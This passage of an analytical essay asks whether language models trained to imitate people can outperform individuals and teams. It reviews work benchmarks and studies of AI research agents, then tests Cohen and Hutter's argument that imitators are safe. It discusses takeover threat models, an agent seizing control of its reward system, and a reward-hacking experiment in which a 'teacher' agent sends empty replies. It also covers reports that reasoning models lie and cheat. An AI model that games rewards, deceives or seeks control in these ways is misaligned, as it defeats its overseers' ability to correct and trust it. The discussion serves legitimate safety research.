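On this evidence, a model can match an experienced professional who has a day to work, at least when somebody has already defined the job. Each request in the benchmark contains all the necessary background, sometimes in more than a dozen files, whereas professionals often have to find out what a client needs. When Patwardhan and colleagues removed some of this context, the models did worse. The benchmark also excludes work that requires talking to other people or relies on a lot of unwritten knowledge. These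 conditions suit a language model because its input contains most of the facts an author would need.

The human standard may not reflect individuals working entirely alone. Reviewers checked each task five times on average, with revisions in between, so they may have helped improve some of the experts' work. The graders also disagreed with one another in 29 per cent of comparisons, so a single verdict is weak evidence about which piece of work was better.

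The graders judged presentation together with content. Claude Opus 4.1 had the best overall score and did especially well on layout and formatting, while GPT-5 was better at following instructions and calculating correctly. All the models sometimes made up data or miscalculated, and in a financial report those errors matter more than poor formatting.

OpenAI's models had help in GDPval, including web search and the ability to run code. GPT-5 and o3 scored higher when set to reason for longer, and GPT-5's win rate rose by five percentage points with a prompt that told it to check its work thoroughly. OpenAI now has an internal successor, GDPval v2. The result reported in IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (2026) is a gain of 6.2 percentage points over OpenAI's own earlier model, so it doesn't measure how either model compares with a person.

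Models do far worse on freelance work. The Remote Labor Index consists of 240 freelance projects, worth $144,000 in total, in fields such as architecture, video, audio and data analysis. Evaluators at the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, compare each result with a paid professional's, as The Decoder's *AI agents can now complete 16 percent of freelance jobs* explains. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 did at least as well as the professional in 16.1 per cent of projects, up from 2.5 per cent for the best system less than eight months earlier. The evaluators assessed only 218 projects before the US government restricted access to the model, but it would have scored 14.6 per cent even if it had failed the rest.

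GPT-5.5 scored 6.3 per cent here, compared with 84.9 per cent on GDPval. Much of the difference probably comes from the type of work. A freelancer who designs a ring or edits a video needs skills that written documents describe but don't contain, and must operate specialised software.

How the work is judged may also matter. In one architecture project, GPT-5.5 used an image generator to produce an attractive picture of the design, but its 3D model was flawed. Evaluators could catch this only by opening and inspecting the 3D model. When the researchers tried using AI judges, the scores for GPT-5.5 were almost three times those given by humans. A judge who considers only how a building design or a report looks will overrate a system that is good at making work look right.

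Models also struggle when information is scattered across many sources. The Decoder's *New benchmark exposes how badly AI struggles with real knowledge work* describes AA-Briefcase, a set of multi-week office projects with thousands of messages, emails and meeting transcripts. Claude Fable 5 had the best results but met every requirement in only 3 per cent of tasks. The article gives no human score for comparison, and a person working alone might also miss details that a project team would remember from the meetings.

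### Two reviewers, and a community

Systematic reviews are useful for comparing models with groups, because much of the work consists of steps that somebody can check. Two people often carry out each step independently, to catch each other's mistakes. *Automating Systematic Reviews with Large Language Models* compares such pairs with otto-SR, a system built from language models:

| Measure | otto-SR | Two people |
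|---|---|---|
| Relevant studies kept (sensitivity) | 96.7% | 81.7% |
| Irrelevant studies rejected (specificity) | 97.9% | 98.1% |
| Data extracted correctly | 93.1% | 79.7% |

Suppose a search finds 5,000 papers, 50 of them relevant. At these rates, otto-SR would miss about two of the 50 and the pair about nine. Each would also let through roughly 100 irrelevant papers. If the missed studies had different results from the others, the pair's review could reach the wrong conclusion.

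The system also reproduced and updated 12 Cochrane reviews in two days, work that would traditionally take about 12 work-years according to the same abstract. That figure is an estimate of the usual effort, and no team did the same work for comparison. Reproducing a review is also easier than producing one, because the original team has already chosen the question and decided what kinds of study count. The published reviews may also have been in the models' training data. *Automation of Systematic Reviews with Large Language Models*, a conference abstract by Cao, covers only screening and data extraction rather than the whole review, and it compares performance on those tasks with that of people with graduate-level training.

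These results concern the truth of the content rather than the quality of the prose. We would also expect them from the analysis by Ortega and colleagues, because the papers are in the system's input and it doesn't have to invent any evidence. But otto-SR's workflow calls a model thousands of times with specific instructions, which is very different from having a model continue a document, so its win is little evidence of what a base model would do if it had to write the review.

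Another test measured models against the work of a whole community. Since May 2024, volunteers in a project called the NanoGPT speedrun have competed in public to train a small language model as fast as possible. They have cut the time from about 45 minutes to under two in 82 steps, an average speedup of just over 4 per cent per step. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* reports that METR had six models try to improve on the 78th record, with up to $10,000 to spend per attempt.

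GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 made no real progress. GPT-5.5 gained about 1 per cent and Claude Opus 4.8 about 1.5 per cent. METR roughly estimates that human contributors needed about 16 hours for each percentage point, so the best agent did the equivalent of about three days of one person's work. The project's maintainer thought about 70 per cent of the agents' ideas were usable, though many weren't very original.

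The agents had an advantage over the early volunteers because they started from the community's best code. They also faced a harder problem, because the volunteers had presumably found the easiest improvements first. Still, the agents added little to what the community had built in two years. Two of the most active contributors told METR that most of their time had gone into ideas that failed, and finished code contains little of what they learned from those failures.

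### Research teams with months

In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) make the most direct comparison with research teams. They took the central questions of two unpublished papers that teams of seven and four people had spent months on and submitted to NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference. One was about the personas that language models adopt, and the other was about detecting when new data differs from what a model was built for. For each question, they gave an agent running Claude Opus 4.8 six days, $3,000 to spend on the model, computing power for experiments and full access to the web. Members of the original teams then reviewed the agent's paper as they would a conference submission.

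The two papers scored 2 and 1 out of 6, both clear rejections. The agents handled all the engineering, including hundreds of experiments and a series of computer failures, and their initial hypotheses resembled those of the original authors. But they tested these hypotheses on small datasets they had made up or picked by hand, and they dropped their most ambitious aims within ten hours.

Lack of time doesn't explain the failure. One agent had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five. Both finished with more than half of their model budget unused, although the instructions encouraged them to use it. A team that takes months may do better partly because it can keep finding useful work to do, and giving an agent more days doesn't help if it has stopped looking for such work.

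The agents could also ask other AI systems to review their drafts. These reviewers raised many of the objections that the human experts later raised, but mixed the fatal ones with minor complaints. Nobody in the process had the judgment to decide which criticisms mattered, and the agents mostly responded by adding caveats instead of reconsidering the approach. In a team, a colleague who sees that an experiment can't answer the question can insist on starting again.

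The experiment does not trace Claude Opus 4.8's failures to the documents it learned from, and the model has had much other training. Published papers could be a cause, because they seldom show researchers abandoning a bad idea. If they are, a model trained on research notebooks and failed projects should do better, which would be worth testing.

The agents' papers were poorly written and poorly reasoned, but the experiments had taken place, the results were real, and Kirgis and colleagues found no sign that the agents had hidden or misrepresented data. One reviewer, David Africa, found the writing "dense and heavily hedged". After a few failed attempts, one agent concluded that no method of the general type could work, which the other reviewer, Viet Nguyen, called "a huge leap". A fact-checker who looked only at the individual numbers would miss this kind of error, because an unjustified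 conclusion can be drawn from true statements.

Two papers are a tiny sample. The reviewers were co-authors of the study, knew that an AI had written the papers, and had their own answers to the same questions. These are serious weaknesses, though GPT-5.6 Sol, running in different software, failed in much the same way on one of the questions. The scores measure the agents' papers against the conference's standard, but the human papers have no score on the same scale. No individual researcher got six days to attempt either question alone. Perhaps most researchers who tried would also have had their papers rejected, in which case the agents did worse than a team but no worse than a typical researcher working alone.

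Some AI-written papers have passed peer review. Kirgis and colleagues mention three papers by AI Scientist-v2 submitted to a conference workshop in 2025, one of which scored above the acceptance threshold. They put little weight on such cases because developers can submit many papers and publicise only the successes. Peer review is also inconsistent. When two NeurIPS committees judged the same papers, they disagreed on about a quarter of the decisions, and about half of the accepted papers would have been rejected if the conference had repeated the process.

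### A base model and its own sources

None of these studies compares a base model with the people whose writing it learned from. To test the ceiling argument directly, researchers would have to make that comparison while varying the number of people and the time they get. They could ask specialists to answer a set of questions alone in ten minutes, alone over a week, and over the same week in teams with an editor. They would then train a separate base model on each kind of answer and give new questions of the same type to the models and to the specialists, who would again work under all three conditions. Some judges would rate the writing, and others would check the facts without seeing the style.

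The results could separate explanations that current tests mix together. If a model trained on the teams' answers beat individuals who had ten minutes but lost to the same individuals after a week, its advantage would be mainly speed. If it still beat them after a week, and a model trained on individuals' week-long answers didn't, collaboration would be the more likely cause. Having each model answer once directly and once after written reasoning would show how much its performance depends on that reasoning.

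The main obstacle is that a few hundred specialists can't write enough text to train a capable language model from scratch, so researchers would have to start with a base model trained on text by millions of other people. They could still measure what the additional text contributed. For example, they could fine-tune one copy of a base model on novelists' unedited drafts and another on the published versions of the same books, then compare new passages from both with passages the novelists wrote alone. This would show how much editing adds, though both copies' abilities would also depend on the base model's original training text.

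## What a ceiling above the individual does to the safety argument

Cohen and Hutter argue that imitators are safe based on what no human has done and very few would want. A model that learns from papers teams spent months on may be able to do things no team member could do alone, so the argument has to hold for teams as well as individuals.

The premise about control holds equally well for groups. No company, army or government has ever gained total control over humanity, so a system that did so would be as poor an imitation of an organisation as of a person. The premise about extinction is a little weaker for groups. Governments have built nuclear arsenals and planned for wars that could kill hundreds of millions of people. But few of those involved wanted such a war, most of the plans were meant to prevent one, and no government has aimed at human extinction.

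But most of Cohen and Hutter's paper consists of rebuttals, and some of these depend on what one person can do.

### Which replies depend on the individual

Several of the replies concern the learning algorithm, so they are equally good or bad whether the training text came from a novelist or a drug company. One responds to Yudkowsky, who argued that a good predictor has to decide what to think about. In his view, the part making these decisions would aim to predict accurately, and might take over the world to get more resources for doing so. Cohen and Hutter reply that this part has only ever affected the computation it belongs to. The simplest account of its effects would include only that computation, so it would have no reason to consider acting on the outside world.

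The reply about fiction, that a human author can't write a plan for world conquest that would work, depends on who the author is. Given months, a general staff can write a workable plan for invading a country, but a novelist can't. No organisation is known to have written one for the whole world, so the reply still holds, but less securely. If a model can combine the knowledge of specialists who never worked together, the lack of such a plan is also weaker evidence that the model couldn't write one.

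The reply about careful work answers an objection from the AI researcher David Krueger. An imitator trained on very competent behaviour might learn the rule "achieve this goal as well as possible" instead of "achieve it as a human would", because the first is often simpler. Such an imitator would be dangerous, since the best way to achieve almost any goal includes gaining control of everything that could interfere with it.

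Cohen and Hutter respond that a model has to explain all its training data, and that a rule on which people act in ordinary human ways in most situations but optimally in a few special ones would be oddly complicated. They also say that nobody has ever acted optimally in this sense. Even very thorough human effort, such as agonising over a paper's wording for hours or making ever smaller chips, is easy to distinguish from taking over the world to make certain of success.

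Large institutions already make chips, and the reply holds up well for them. A manufacturer that wanted to be as certain as possible of meeting its targets would have to control its suppliers, its rivals and every government that might tax it. Real manufacturers set a budget, miss some deadlines and sell chips with known faults. Their documents record these limits, and editing doesn't remove them. A paper can be far more polished than anything its authors would write in an afternoon and still show that they stopped work when their grant ran out.

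In answer to another objection, Cohen and Hutter describe human planning as "not laboriously optimized, a bit lazy, pretty high quality". This describes one person at a keyboard better than it describes the plans for a Moon landing. Their second answer, which doesn't depend on laziness, is that even if a subroutine works out which emails would get a factory built, something still has to send them. Developers do give models access to email, but a faithful imitator would send only what its demonstrators would have sent.

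### Faster, more numerous or smarter

The limit on ability changes more. In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom distinguishes three ways in which a system could greatly exceed human intelligence. *Superintelligence 5*, a reading group's guide to the relevant chapter, summarises them:

- A speed superintelligence does what a human does, but much faster.
- A collective superintelligence consists of many smaller intellects that work together.
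- A quality superintelligence can do intellectual tasks that humans can't do in practice, however long they have.

Speed is the easiest advantage over humans for an imitator to gain. A model that takes 260 seconds to write a paper that took people 1,000 hours is about 14,000 times faster, and its text can look just as human. This speedup applies only to thinking and writing, so it doesn't shorten a chemical reaction that takes a day.

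An imitator could also become part of a collective, because developers can easily copy it. How much this helps depends on the task. In the guide's example, a person who thinks ten times faster finds a fact on the internet ten times sooner, but ten people searching separately are only a bit faster than one. Human groups also benefit from their members' different knowledge. Copies of one model share the same knowledge and mistakes, so a thousand copies are much less useful than a thousand independent experts. But each copy already has some knowledge of chemistry, statistics and law, and can combine them without coordinating with others.

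Under the definition on the EA Forum, a discussion site for the effective altruism movement, a collective superintelligence must vastly outperform any current cognitive system across many very general domains. If existing organisations count as cognitive systems, a large group of competent imitators might not qualify.

A commenter on *Superintelligence 5* also doubted that adding researchers helps much. By the commenter's count, significant advances per scientist fell by a factor of 1,000 to 10,000 from 1800 to 2000, which the commenter attributed to a limit on how many new results a field can absorb. Others replied that earlier scientists had made the easy discoveries. One said that experiments on graphene, a form of carbon one atom thick, had become much harder within a few years of the first Nobel-winning work. The commenters had no data to distinguish between these explanations. Fast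 imitators could read each other's papers more quickly than people can, but they would face the same hard experiments.

Imitation gives the least reason to expect quality superintelligence. Doing alone what previously took a chemist, a statistician and an editor would not show that a system has it, because people could already do the task together.

However, Bostrom argues that each form could eventually lead to the others. Fast imitators of AI researchers could build a system that imitates nobody, and they would still be imitating humans in doing so, since human researchers are already trying to build such systems. If that system were a sufficiently competent long-term planning agent, Cohen and Hutter themselves think it could plausibly cause human extinction. Their argument could therefore be right about the imitators and still offer no protection from the systems they build.

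Some people who favour imitation hope to make AI safer by running many fast imitators. The forum post *just imitate humans* asks whether enough human-imitating agents, running much faster than people, could prevent anyone from making an unfriendly artificial general intelligence. If so, the agents would have more influence over the world's technology than any person or ordinary organisation has had. Each agent might still act like a human at every step, but that would no longer limit what they could do together.

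### A year of papers in an afternoon

Suppose that a laboratory publishes 20 papers a year on new catalysts, each 13,000 tokens long, and that a model has learned to write papers nobody can distinguish from the laboratory's own. Suppose also that automated equipment has already run the experiments, so the model doesn't have to invent results. One copy of the model then writes the year's papers in 87 minutes.

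In its real year, the laboratory publishes a paper about every 18 days. A chemical company tries the catalyst from the first paper, finds that it gives off a toxic gas in a full-sized reactor, and tells the laboratory. The later papers avoid that compound. When the model writes all 20 papers in an afternoon, nobody has time to try anything between the first and the last. A later paper might still thank a company for its feedback, as the laboratory's papers sometimes do, even though no company has sent any.

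The model makes no more mistakes per paper than the laboratory does. If 5 per cent of papers from either source recommend something dangerous, 20 papers contain one such recommendation on average. The laboratory publishes that paper by itself, and people have more than two weeks to respond before the next one. If a company's software acts on all 20 of the model's papers that evening, the dangerous recommendation takes effect at the same time as everything that depends on it.

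Running more copies also makes rare events more frequent. In a four-hour afternoon, 1,000 copies would write about 55,000 papers, as many as the laboratory publishes in nearly 2,800 years. If one paper in a million accidentally describes something catastrophic, the laboratory would publish one every 50,000 years on average. The copies would write one about every 18 afternoons, even if they imitated the laboratory perfectly.

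The guarantee from imitation may therefore hold for each paper, but it doesn't cover the effects of publishing 55,000 papers in a day. No laboratory has ever done that, so we can't infer the effects from how laboratories behave. Cohen and Hutter's imitation theorem doesn't cover them either. It is stated in steps rather than seconds, and its bound weakens as the number of steps grows. It also assumes that the world responds in the same way whoever is acting, which is false if readers can't keep up with the papers.

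Cohen and Hutter could reply that they claim only that an imitator won't take total control and let humanity die out, and that no number of chemistry papers amounts to a plan for doing so. This seems right, because conquest takes coordination, and copies that each imitate a laboratory have no reason to coordinate on it. But the reply doesn't cover accidents, or an operator who chooses which papers to request and acts on all of them at once, and so provides the common purpose that the copies lack.

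Speed can also help people find mistakes, because other copies could review all 55,000 papers by the next morning, but those copies would tend to miss the same errors as the copies that wrote the papers. Independent checks work better where they exist. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, discusses an automated system's proof of a mathematical conjecture, which the proof-checking program Lean accepted. He thinks we are in the early stages of a period when science and technology advance faster than people can understand the results. Lean can confirm that a proof is correct even if nobody has understood it, but no similar program can confirm that a catalyst is safe in a factory.

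### Rewarding an imitator

The discussion so far has covered only models trained to imitate. Cohen and Hutter contrast these imitators with planning agents trained to be "as competent as possible, not as human-like as possible", and suggest that regulators could treat the two differently. Current language models combine both kinds of training, so an exemption for pure imitators would cover few of the systems people use.

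Developers often limit how far reinforcement learning can move a model from its imitative base. They measure the distance by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. If π(*a*) is the probability that the trained agent takes action *a*, and β(*a*) is the base model's probability, then

KL(π‖β) = Σₐ π(*a*) × ln(π(*a*)/β(*a*))

The divergence is measured in nats. If the agent always does something that the base model would do with probability *q*, the divergence is ln(1/*q*). A limit of 10 nats therefore lets the agent always do something that the base model would do about once in 22,000 cases. If the agent did something to which the base model gives zero probability, the divergence would be infinite.

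This doesn't guarantee that the agent will avoid everything its demonstrators would never do. Cohen and colleagues, who include the AI researchers Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, show that the guarantee fails because the base model only approximates the demonstrator. Suppose the demonstrator would never take a certain action, but the base model hasn't seen enough data to rule it out and gives it a probability of one in 1,000. The base model is still an excellent imitation, but an agent that copies it exactly has zero divergence from the base model and infinite divergence from the demonstrator. If the action earns a high reward, reinforcement learning can make it certain with a divergence of only 6.9 nats from the base model.

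Their main theorem shows that such openings are hard to avoid. It concerns an ideal imitator that considers every computable explanation of the demonstrator's behaviour and gives more weight to shorter programs. For each explanation, there is another program that behaves identically until some event *E* that has never happened, and then pursues as much reward as possible. No past data can tell the two programs apart. The reward-seeking one therefore keeps at least 2^(−Δ) times the weight of the other, where

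Δ = *K*(*U*) + *K*(*E*) + *K*(*vξ*) + *d*

*K* is the length in bits of the shortest program that specifies something, *U* is the goal that the agent is rewarded for, and *d* is a small constant. The remaining term involves *v*, the level of reward the agent aims for, and *ξ*, the probability that the imitator gives to the history so far.

Once *E* happens, the agent can switch to pursuing reward for a total penalty proportional to Δ. If Δ were 100 bits, the penalty would be about 69 nats over the rest of the agent's lifetime, however long. Cohen and colleagues consider it fairly plausible that an agent could keep its reward close to the maximum permanently only by unsafe means, such as taking control of the system that rewards it.

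More training data helps surprisingly little. It adds examples of familiar events, but some simple event that has never happened before is nearly always still to come. As the data grows, the complexity of the simplest such event increases more slowly than any computable function that grows without limit. Cohen and colleagues compare this to the way self-driving cars keep meeting new road conditions despite enormous datasets.

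The bound does not depend on who the demonstrator was. A careful team with months to work would be no better a source than one person typing, because the agent exploits the imitator's uncertainty about what the team would do, not the team's own behaviour.

### The silent teacher

Cohen and colleagues tested part of this with the base version of Mixtral, an open language model. They trained an agent to play a teacher in a conversation with a student, played by Mixtral. After each reply from the student, the agent received a reward based on how positive the reply sounded. The agent had a KL budget of 10 or 20 nats for the whole 256-token conversation.

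With 20 nats, the teacher agent learned to send empty replies. The student also said nothing, which counted as neutral and earned half the maximum reward. Because empty replies are short, the agent could fit many of them into one conversation. The first few used most of its budget. After that, the base model gave further empty replies a high probability, so continuing used almost none. With 10 nats, the agent tried the same strategy, with moderate success. Another language model compared the transcripts and rated the base model's teaching above the 20-nat agent's 89 per cent of the time.

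Cohen and colleagues doubt that even one in 22,000 real teaching conversations has a teacher who repeatedly says nothing to a student who "didn't want to bother" them. If they are right, the 10-nat agent had moved further from human teachers than from the model that imitates them. Longer conversations with the same total budget contained at least as large a share of empty replies, although the average divergence per token was lower. A small divergence per token can therefore accompany a large change in behaviour.

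The experiment produced an unhelpful teacher, which is far less serious than a catastrophe. It also didn't test the theorem's assumption that the plans that earn the most reward are generally simple. Silence is simple, but not because it earns a high reward. The theorem describes an ideal learner that nobody can build, so it is more a reason for caution about better imitators than a prediction about any existing model.

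Cohen and colleagues propose using the cautious imitator from the earlier theorem as the base. This imitator very probably never gives an action more probability than the demonstrator would, so an agent that stays close to it also stays close to the demonstrator. They summarise the change as replacing "Don't do anything I wouldn't do" with "Don't do anything I mightn't do". But nobody has a practical version yet, and the imitator sometimes has to ask the demonstrator for help, which isn't possible when the training data is finished text.

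### How much of the ability comes from imitation

Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, is more reassured by today's combination of imitation and reward. In *Foom & Doom 2* (2025), he estimates that 99 per cent of the explanation for a language model's competent behaviour is that humans would do something similar. He gives partly invented probabilities of a model writing a difficult proof correctly. An untrained network might succeed with probability 10⁻⁵⁰. Training on text raises this to 0.1 per cent, training on human preferences to 1 per cent, and reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers to 30 per cent. On this view, reward mostly selects among behaviours the model already learned from people.

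Measured in powers of ten, imitation accounts for about 95 per cent of the improvement in this example. But the remainder turns a model that nearly always fails into one that succeeds almost a third of the time. Raising the probability of success from 0.1 per cent to 30 per cent can require a divergence of as little as 1.5 nats from the base model, so a model can stay close to its base and still become far more capable. A small adjustment is enough to bring out a rare proof, and could also bring out a rare deception. Byrnes's picture is therefore compatible with the warning from Cohen and colleagues.

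Byrnes himself expects the balance to change. He thinks that kind behaviour in human text is usually sincere, so a model that imitates it usually stays kind in new circumstances. Training on preferences preserves that advantage, but rewarding success however it is achieved weakens it, and he cites reports that reasoning models lie and cheat more than earlier ones. He doesn't know whether better training could prevent this loss completely. He argues that if language models ever became superintelligent, they would have had far more training for competence, and human text would influence them much less.

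Some informal evidence points the other way. In the introduction to *Interview with Steven Byrnes on His Mainline Takeoff* (2026), the interviewer is surprised at how capable the latest version of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, has become while remaining friendly and accepting correction. This is one user's impression, and both sincere and deceptive models would be friendly in ordinary use.

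In *Why we should expect ruthless sociopath ASI* (2026), Byrnes agrees that pure imitators are not ruthless by default, but he thinks this won't help for long because they can't get far beyond human data. He imagines sealing millions of language models in a virtual world for the equivalent of thousands of years. Humans started without writing and invented science and industry with no outside help, but Byrnes thinks today's models could not do anything similar because they would need a way to decide which new ideas to keep. He argues that this selection could only work for that long if it depended on what the ideas achieve. He thinks it would replace the influence of human text over the centuries, and the models would become ruthless.

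A commenter objected that a perfect imitator of humans would invent writing, because humans did. If the models in the box fail to invent it, they are bad imitators, and their failure is not evidence of a limit on imitation. Human inventors also care about results without being ruthless, so a model that imitated how they learn might keep their social instincts.

Byrnes replied that a language model can imitate someone before and after a month of studying category theory, a branch of mathematics, but not the change in between. He thinks a model trained on the diaries of 1,000 students would learn category theory and the usual misunderstandings, but not how to learn a subject missing from its training data. Learning how to learn is harder still from finished text, because a published textbook contains neither the diaries nor the misunderstandings. Developers could test his claim by training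 a model on many such diaries and then giving it a new subject to learn.
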